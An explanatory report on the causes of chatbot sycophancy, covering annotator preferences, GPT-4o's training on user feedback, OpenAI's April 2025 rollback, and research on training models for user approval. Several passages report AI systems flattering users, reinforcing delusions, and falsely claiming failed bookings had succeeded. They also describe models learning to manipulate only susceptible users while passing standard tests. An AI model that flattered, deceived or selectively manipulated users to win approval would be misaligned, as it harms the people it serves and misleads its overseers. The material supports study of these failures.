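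The strongest challenge to blaming annotators comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested three recent models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. The three learn from comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Averaged over the models, the percentage of sycophantic replies changed like this:

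| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning | After training on comparisons | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or validates the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the rise in sycophancy came during fine-tuning. Later training on comparisons increased it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after fine-tuning came in a still later stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which does not depend on anyone's taste. During that stage, OLMo 3 went from siding with users' opinions 82% of the time to 94%.

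This doesn't rule out that annotators influenced ChatGPT. People wrote many of the replies that OpenAI used to fine-tune InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT, so their tastes could have entered at that stage. These three models also lacked a reward based on users' ratings, like the one OpenAI added for GPT-4o. Still, Yang and colleagues show that better comparisons alone would probably not remove sycophancy.

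Current models still agree with users when they shouldn't, and some of this agreement arises only when people use them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points, without further training.

### "Delve" and other favourite words

By 2024, readers had noticed that ChatGPT overused certain words. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of 10,000 summaries of medical papers from 2020. They identified 21 words that GPT-3.5 overused and that had also become more common in published summaries by 2024 with no other obvious cause. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in GPT-3.5's text, compared with 0.3 in published summaries.

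A popular explanation is that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and that ChatGPT picked it up from African annotators. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, which collects texts from many countries, and found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common. The search could easily have missed a real difference, because most of the national collections contain only about a million words, and "delve" turns up only about once per million words on Wikipedia.

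The available evidence about OpenAI's annotators doesn't support the claim either. The largest groups in the survey of InstructGPT's annotators were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. The Kenyan workers in TIME's investigation did not choose between ChatGPT's replies. Nigerians may have worked on other projects, but nobody has shown that ChatGPT picked up the word from them.

Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between summaries with and without the overused words. The participants had no clear preference overall but disliked summaries that used "delve" in the first sentence. The researchers suspected that some participants already knew the word as a sign of AI writing. Forcing GPT-3.5 to include particular words may also have made those summaries worse.

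They avoided this problem in a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). They first compared a base version of Llama 3.2 with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions, which used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. They then had the trained version write hundreds of summaries on each topic, and picked pairs of similar length, one with many of the words it overused and one with few.

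The team recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and excluded nearly half the participants for carelessness or not finishing. Those who remained made 4,039 choices and picked the summary with more of the favourite words 52.4% of the time. With β at 0.05, this small preference is enough to turn even odds into about 7 to 1.

Even so, the experiment cannot explain "delve", because the researchers had removed every summary containing any of the original 21 words. It also doesn't show that the preference is regional, because they recruited nobody from Europe or North America for comparison. Juzek and Ward suggest other possible causes. Annotators tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more popular. People skimming an unfamiliar subject may also take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality. If so, giving annotators more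 time might change the result more than hiring them in a different country.

The overused words change from one model to the next. GPT-4o mini used "delves" only 23 times per million words, but "underscores" 1,049 times, up from 60 in GPT-3.5. OpenAI may have intervened, or annotators may have tired of the older words, but Juzek and Ward could not tell. Models also still overuse some constructions, such as "not X, but Y". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes this habit partly to marketing copy on the web and probably more to annotators' rankings. The role of the rankings is an inference, because the study compared trained models with human writing but not with base models.

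### Loss of variety

A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time, which researchers call mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators are partly responsible because people like text that feels familiar, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators had scored replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. Within these pairs, annotators tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the reply whose wording was more predictable according to a base model.

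*Verbalized Sampling* then works out what this bias does in training. Suppose the reward for a reply y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = quality + α · ln π₀(y|x)

where π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving that reply, and α is the strength of the bias. With this reward, the ideal model's probability for each reply is proportional to

π₀(y|x)^γ · e^(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If two jokes are equally good, the second factor is the same for both. Suppose the starting model tells the first joke 60% of the time and the second 40%. Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and training doesn't change those shares. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, γ is 6. Training then raises the odds of the first joke over the second from 1.5 to about 11 (1.5 to the sixth power), so the model tells the first joke 92% of the time.

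A more accurate reward model would only learn the bias more closely. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, but they used predictability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. The estimates are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't measure how much variety ChatGPT loses to it.

Much of the lost variety is still inside the model. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several replies with the probability of each, instead of a single reply. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. They tested models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and more capable models benefited more.

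The problem continued into 2026. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. It traces this to post-training but not to annotators in particular.

Evidence is mixed on how the separate training stages affect variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes earlier research in which fine-tuning preserved variety but training on comparisons reduced it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data.

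Some repetition also comes from the training data. AI-written stories often feature a lighthouse keeper called Elias, and *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces him to documents in that data. Annotators may still have contributed. The documents could have made Elias the most likely hero, and annotators' preference for the familiar could then have made other heroes rarer.

### Opinions and culture

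Fact-checking cannot settle which reply is better on many moral and political questions, so who the annotators are matters more. Training can also turn the preference of a narrow majority of annotators into the answer that nearly every user gets, and hiring more people with the same mix of views would not change that.

Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment show that different groups of judges produce different data, but culture is only one possible reason. Chatbot Arena's visitors picked whichever reply they liked, while Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values, and the two groups saw different conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who judges, what examples they see and what the task asks of them, but they cannot separate these influences with their data.

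In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people judge the same replies in two versions of a task. The 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data, with two students for each pair. In one version, they scored each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better reply or stated no preference. The researchers kept the instructions vague to leave room for personal judgment.

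The two students made the same choice 59% of the time, but each student's choices matched their own scores only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one version rather than a complete reversal. Few pairs caused serious disagreement in both versions. Some apparent clashes of values between annotators may therefore come from the form of the question, or from people answering differently on another day.

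A chatbot's opinions are also hard to trace to its annotators, because they can change with the user. In Yang and colleagues' opinion test, users described themselves and their beliefs before asking about politics, philosophy or language technology. The final models agreed with the user 93% of the time. A conservative and a liberal could therefore ask the same model the same question and each conclude that it shared their politics. Its answers to people who reveal nothing about themselves may still lean one way, and those answers are a better test of whose opinions it has learned.

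## 2024 to April 2025: users' choices as a reward for GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-4o the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024, and over the next year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. It trained these updates partly on users' choices between replies. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes the method, which staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two replies to the same message and asked which was better.

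The Journal's account comes from unnamed people who worked on the model. One of them said that OpenAI first trained a language model to have the same preferences as users, and then "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". This is essentially InstructGPT's method, with users in place of annotators. ChatGPT could show users more comparisons in a day than InstructGPT's rankings contained in total (at most about 1.2 million), though users were free to ignore them.

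Unlike annotators, users judged replies only by their own taste. According to a later Journal article, carried by To Vima, the two replies differed only slightly. When both contain the same facts, a user can choose only by tone, wording or layout, so many of these choices probably taught the model more about style than about accuracy.

### More daily users

Schechner and colleagues report that training on user signals significantly increased ChatGPT's daily users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Staff could track GPT-4o's contribution on internal dashboards, and the company promoted the results in Slack and at staff meetings. But the Journal gives no figures, and GPT-4o could also handle sound and images, which may have attracted people regardless of its conversational style.

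*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI hired a company in early 2023 to measure how often people used the chatbot. Measuring this was controversial at the time because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

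An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that people return because ChatGPT is useful, but they can have other reasons. In late 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but it does mean that a company can't assume it helps its most frequent users the most.

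### First place on LM Arena

GPT-4o also reached the top of Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, with record scores. OpenAI followed the ranking closely and put an anonymous version of the model on the site before release. According to Schechner and colleagues, versions trained heavily on user signals did far better there than expected.

Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* (2024) describes one such trial. In November 2024, a new GPT-4o spent about a week on the site as "anonymous-chatbot", collected more than 8,000 votes and took first place from a Google model. Its score for creative writing rose from 1365 to 1402. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, so this 37-point lead means that voters would choose the new version over the old one about 55% of the time. The new version also came first when the site adjusted for style,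 so longer or more heavily formatted replies don't fully explain its success.

LM Arena could not provide an independent check on training of this kind. Its visitors, like ChatGPT's users, choose between two replies, and OpenAI ran similar tests to calculate an internal "win rate". If both groups like being agreed with, a model that has learned to agree will do well with both. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the preference for agreeable replies grew with the stakes of the user's claim, from 7.8 percentage points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 points for high-stakes ones.

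In a memo of December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still gave first place on LM Arena as an example of what better use of user signals should achieve.

### Little change on capability tests

The versions that did well on LM Arena showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, people who worked on them told the Journal. Outside tests of released versions fit this account. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. Its *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* lists 129 for the November version and 128 for the original from May, and its *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* lists 127 for the August version.

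Another testing group, Artificial Analysis, found that GPT-4o's November version scored lower than its August version. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT’s latest model may be a regression in performance* reports that the model's overall score fell from 77 to 71, the same as the cheaper GPT-4o mini's, and that its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 51% to 39%. But the November version wrote more than twice as fast, according to Digital Trends, and Artificial Analysis asked whether OpenAI had switched to a smaller model. If it had, the lower scores may have had nothing to do with users' choices.

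An update could also raise both users' approval of GPT-4o and its ability. In March 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had become better at coding and at following detailed instructions. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that this version reached second place on LM Arena. OpenAI changed several things in each update, so none of these results isolates the effect of training the model on users' choices, but they do show that a model can become much more popular without becoming more capable.

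OpenAI couldn't always explain why users preferred one version of a model. In August 2024, it announced an update that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer", but added that it was still researching how to measure and describe such changes in behaviour. A preference alone doesn't show whether users like a version's clearer explanations or its compliments. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also record that GPT-4o used more emojis from January 2025 and fewer from March.

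Some employees had warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe. Schechner and colleagues report that engineers kept using the signals in later updates because GPT-4o had been so successful with users.

### A new reward in April 2025

The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, separate from the older side-by-side method. As in the antibiotics example, a model can earn more thumbs-up without satisfying more people if it pleases already satisfied users enough that they bother to click, and praise may do this.

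*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published on 29 April 2025, described users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as something the company already used to teach its models. In a longer explanation on 2 May, OpenAI called the reward based on these ratings "additional". Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as to choose training examples, but it did not explain the difference.

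The update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher training data and other adjustments. OpenAI believed that, together, these changes had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had limited sycophancy. It didn't say what that signal measured.

### How the balance can tip

An invented example shows what weakening the main signal can do. A user asks ChatGPT about a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight v and approval has weight w, the total rewards are

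candid = 1.0v + 0.3w

flattering = 0.6v + 0.9w

If the main signal has weight v and approval has weight w, the candid reply leads by 0.4v on the main signal and the flattering reply leads by 0.6w on approval. The flattering reply scores higher overall when w is more than two-thirds of v.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of approval | Candid reply's reward | Flattering reply's reward | Flattering replies after training |
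|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 60% |

The last column shows the ideal model under a drift penalty with β = 0.05, assuming the starting model gives the two replies equally often. Raising approval's weight from 0.5 to 0.8 turns a mostly candid model into a mostly flattering one. Approval has the same weight in the third row as in the first, so the ranking flips only because the main signal has less weight.

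Two changes can also be harmful together even if each is harmless alone, so testing them separately can miss the problem. Suppose side-by-side choices and thumbs both favour the flattering reply to the same degree, and each has a weight of 0.4. If only one is added to the main signal, the candid reply scores higher, by 1.12 to 0.96. If both are added, approval has a total weight of 0.8, and the flattering reply scores higher.

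The weight at which the flattering reply scores higher also depends on the question. If a user makes a mistake in a sum, a reply that praises the working and accepts the wrong answer might score only 0.1 on the main signal. With the same approval scores as before, it would get the higher total only if approval's weight passed 1.5. At a weight of 0.8, the model would correct the sum but still praise the business plan, so good results in mathematics would be little evidence of good advice. OpenAI has not published the real weights or scores, and the example shows only that changes like those it described could have this effect.

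### The decision to launch

Engineers created many versions of the April update, each trained slightly differently. They kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested these on some users. Staff came to call one version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it each day.

The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, and had trained GPT-4o on side-by-side choices for some time. Good results on these measures therefore showed that the training had worked as intended, but were weak evidence that the replies were better for users. OpenAI later wrote that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

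The offline tests, which OpenAI runs without live users, also generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this work part of the approval process. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users.

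Staff who talked to the new version were less impressed. OpenAI has experienced staff try each model in what it calls a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH had felt off because it was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

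In OpenAI's milder account, some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Staff may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a formal test result, or treated excessive praise as a matter of tone. But if the Times's sources are right, some of the people responsible for ChatGPT's tone had identified sycophancy before the launch.

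OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the judgment of experienced testers because the users who had tried the model liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI's two accounts and its release notes give the main dates. Altman's comments on the new version come from The Decoder (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update. |
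| Friday 25 April | It completed the release. Its notes mentioned memory, problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to replies, but not the new reward. |
| Saturday 26 April | OpenAI monitored early use and feedback. By then, Altman had praised the model's improved personality but admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. |
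| Monday 28 April | It began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Teams met in San Francisco to find the cause. |
| Tuesday 29 April | It announced that it had withdrawn the update and published its first explanation. |
| Friday 2 May | It published the longer explanation. |

Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that users spent the weekend sharing examples on social media. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. When another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, ChatGPT said they might be closer to that than they realised. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

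These complaints don't necessarily contradict the A/B tests. They came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, and most people in the tests may have liked the replies. Praise that is pleasant in one reply can also become irritating or suspicious in every reply. OpenAI first gave a similar explanation, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

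### Which change was responsible?

According to the Times, OpenAI's teams examined how HH had been trained and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in public, calling its findings an "early assessment" and writing that the changes to user feedback, memory and training data may each have contributed. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the new reward had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

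OpenAI published no experiment that separated these causes. One way to separate them would be to train several copies of HH, each without one of the changes, and give them all the same sycophancy test. OpenAI had checked each change individually before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. But its approval process had no sycophancy test, so those checks were unlikely to show how much each change contributed to the sycophancy.

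The system prompt is another possible cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the correction. Fortune (2025) reported that the earlier one supposedly included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI has confirmed that it changed the prompt on the Sunday night and expected this to reduce much of the harm quickly. But an instruction can counteract behaviour learned in training, so even a successful correction would not show that the old prompt caused the problem.

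OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. The Journal also describes the restored model as sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

If OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward in the April update, GG was trained without it, so the reward can't explain GG's sycophancy. The older side-by-side choices may partly explain it, since OpenAI had been using them to train GPT-4o's updates. Fine-tuning or other parts of training could also have contributed. The thumbs reward may have made an existing problem much worse, but the public evidence doesn't show that it created the problem.

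### Alleged harms

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some cases began before the April update. In March, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no one else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to the chatbot about suicide that month and died in April. His parents have sued OpenAI for wrongful death.

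By early 2026, a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing, according to the Journal article in To Vima. Victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. One complaint, described in Daily Journal, alleges that GPT-4o encouraged an entrepreneur's belief that he had found a trillion-dollar cure for sleep apnoea and agreed that powerful enemies were watching him. It also alleges that OpenAI instructed the model to "never change or quit the conversation", which, if true, would be a separate cause of the model's behaviour from training on users' choices.

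Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) covers a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions. He allegedly used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

HH was available for less than a week, so it cannot have caused problems that began in March or in the summer. The wider claim is about GPT-4o as a whole. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by early 2026, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, so it would probably appear in many such cases even if it were no riskier than other models. OpenAI says it is still unclear to what extent chatbots cause these crises and whether the people affected would have become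 ill anyway.

Some users credit the same model with helping them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025 and later helped him repair his relationship with his parents. In October 2025, Altman acknowledged that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. Users in either group could have given the model a thumbs-up or used it every day.

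## Experiments in training on user feedback, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI has published little about how user feedback alone affects a model, and GPT-4o's updates changed too many things at once for anyone to isolate that effect. Other researchers have trained models only on user approval, or changed only the weight given to approval in training and compared the results. Most of them used simulated users or old chat logs, but Meta could test its models on the public.

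### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the simulated users approved or disapproved of the chatbot's replies, and training then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The next round used the updated chatbot. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, can learn directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

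The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 128,000 opening prompts for four situations:

| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it and leave out the risks |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
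| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, and enjoying it at first | Play down the harm, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, although nobody had shown the chatbot how to lie or manipulate. Its replies varied at random, and training kept reinforcing the ones that scored better. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

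In the first version of the therapy-style talk, every user rewarded encouragement. This was unrealistic, so the researchers then made only a small share of users susceptible. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Other differences between the groups also worked as cues, so the notes didn't have to mention gullibility.

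An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose sound advice pleases 80% of ordinary users but only 20% of susceptible ones, while encouragement pleases 10% and 90%:

| What the chatbot does | Users pleased overall |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

The third chatbot earns the most approval. A company that compared it with the first in an A/B test would see a small improvement and no sign of harm.

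Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. Users reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk, and a chatbot with a memory of past conversations has even more information about them.

### Remedies that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety-training examples into every round. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour fell little. But its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity improved, which could have misled a developer into thinking the remedy had worked. Even without the added examples, those tests often missed the harm. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original.

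The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This helped more, but not reliably. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini was much worse at recognising this as harmful. In therapy-style talk and on political questions, GPT-4o-mini removed the openly harmful examples, but the chatbot could still become harmful by training on the borderline ones that passed.

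The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues call their advice scenario unrealistic, but argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of people rate replies this way. The higher approval for risky conversations with Claude suggests that some do. But the simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns. The chatbot also had no separate reward for accuracy or safety, whereas OpenAI combines several reward signals, some of which should count against a false claim or dangerous advice.

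### Love reactions on Meta AI

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. Only about one in a thousand does, so the team over-represented those replies in the training data, making them 100,000 of a million examples. They preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted that a new user would still be active in the second week.

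The team tested the model on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. The model's average score for each version's replies to 10,000 prompts correlated closely (0.95) with the rate of hearts that version received from the public. Meta could therefore estimate before a release whether users would react more or less warmly.

Han and colleagues then used the prediction as a reward. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot, changing only the weight for hearts and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety the same. Each version answered at least a million prompts from the public.

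| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The versions differed only in that weight, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence of what rewarding users' approval does. The 28% rise in hearts at the higher weight is clear, but the 9.7% rise at the lower weight is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%. Safety scores fell in both versions.

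Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version. Their replies were also more cheerful, but not longer. At the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. It had learned to do this because users often give a heart as they leave, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

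Farewells probably account for little of the gain, however. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If those extra replies became twice as likely to receive a heart, the total number of hearts would rise by only about 2%. Much of the remaining increase may have come from the warmer tone, since hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

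The model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Removing suspect examples from its training data barely improved how it scored refusals, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to offset those low scores.

### Four biases in a thumbs-up

Another Meta team decided against rewarding predicted approval directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons, but the team also trained models to predict user signals, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

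The thumbs-up predictor and the annotators' reward model generally rated the same versions as better. Nie and colleagues still considered the predictor unsuitable as a direct reward because they had found four biases in such predictors.

Users often vote late in a conversation. Suppose a user asks for a holiday plan, the chatbot asks about the budget, and the user gives the finished plan a thumbs-up. The question improved the plan but received no vote. A predictor trained on many such conversations learns to score long answers higher than questions, and a chatbot trained against it would learn to guess what the user wants instead of asking.

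Votes also cluster at farewells, where thanks and flattery are common. The predictor can then attribute the votes to these pleasantries, as happened with Meta's hearts. Nie and colleagues connect this bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

The share of positive votes varies from task to task. Suppose 90% of votes on romantic role-play and 30% of votes on generated images are positive, and both tasks receive the same number of votes. A model that always predicts a thumbs-up for role-play and a thumbs-down for images will be right 80% of the time, even though it can't distinguish a good image from a bad one. A chatbot might also raise its score by turning the conversation towards romance.

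Finally, a user who has enjoyed the conversation so far is more likely to approve of the latest reply, so the predictor gives too much weight to signs of satisfaction in earlier messages. It may then score a poor reply to a satisfied user above a good reply to one who was already annoyed.

Nie and colleagues describe these biases but publish no measurements of them. To address the biases, they used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies. A model wrote several replies to a real user's message, and the team added the highest-scoring one to the fine-tuning data if its score was high enough.

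Training could over-optimise for annotators' judgments too. According to the reward model, version 12's replies to users' messages beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. But in the A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team then set a limit of 65%, aimed for about 60%, and treated an unusually high score as a warning.

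A chatbot can also pick up habits by imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation. When the team hid all emojis from the reward model, this imitation still raised the average number per reply from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, so correcting the votes would not have prevented the increase.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. Some also added features such as image generation, so the increases don't measure the effect of training alone.

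### Learning from users' corrections

Developers can learn what was wrong with a reply from a written correction, but not from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The idea of using written corrections is older than ChatGPT. Han and colleagues name JUICER as a forerunner, a 2022 project that used ratings and written criticism from users to correct a chatbot's poor replies.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, make a strong case for this approach. They used chats from WildChat, where about 27% of users' messages asked for another attempt and gave some indication of what to change. Only about 1% expressed praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were corrections or refinements of this kind. The method has four steps:

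1. A language model finds messages in which users correct or refine a reply.
2. The chatbot rewrites that reply, using what the user wrote.
3. A reward model discards rewrites that score lower than the original, and a further filter removes other low-quality examples.
4. Training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely as an answer to the user's earlier request.

The chatbot also receives a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from their past conversations, so it can learn that one user wants statistics and another wants a short answer.

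The team applied this to Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. An AI judge compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's original replies in WildChat, and the share of the model's replies it preferred rose from 32.5% to 52.0% after training. Ten people also each compared 50 pairs of replies, and the trained model beat the starting model 72.6% of the time.

The users' corrections account for only about 6 percentage points of this 19.5-point improvement. When the model wrote new replies without seeing either the correction or its first attempt, the same kind of training still raised the figure to 46.3%, a gain of about 14 points.

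Filtering mattered more, since without it the average gain on the tests based on users' conversations fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Liu and colleagues had found that a reward model often scored a rewrite made without the user's complaint higher than one made with it. Jin and colleagues' filter removes many of the rewrites that the complaint did not improve. But the filter relies on a conventional reward model, so the method still needs something other than the user to judge responses.

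The researchers also tried corrections in mathematics, and the average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Simulated users pointed to the step that contained an error, using solutions that people had already checked. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a problem often can't identify the wrong step.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how likely each token of its original reply would then have been. The training signal for a token is

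ln(probability with the next message / probability without it)

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains about the extra words. If the complaint lowered the probability of the word "water" from 40% to 1%, the signal would be about −3.7, and training would make that word less likely. If the user's next message is about an unrelated subject, it hardly changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on training.

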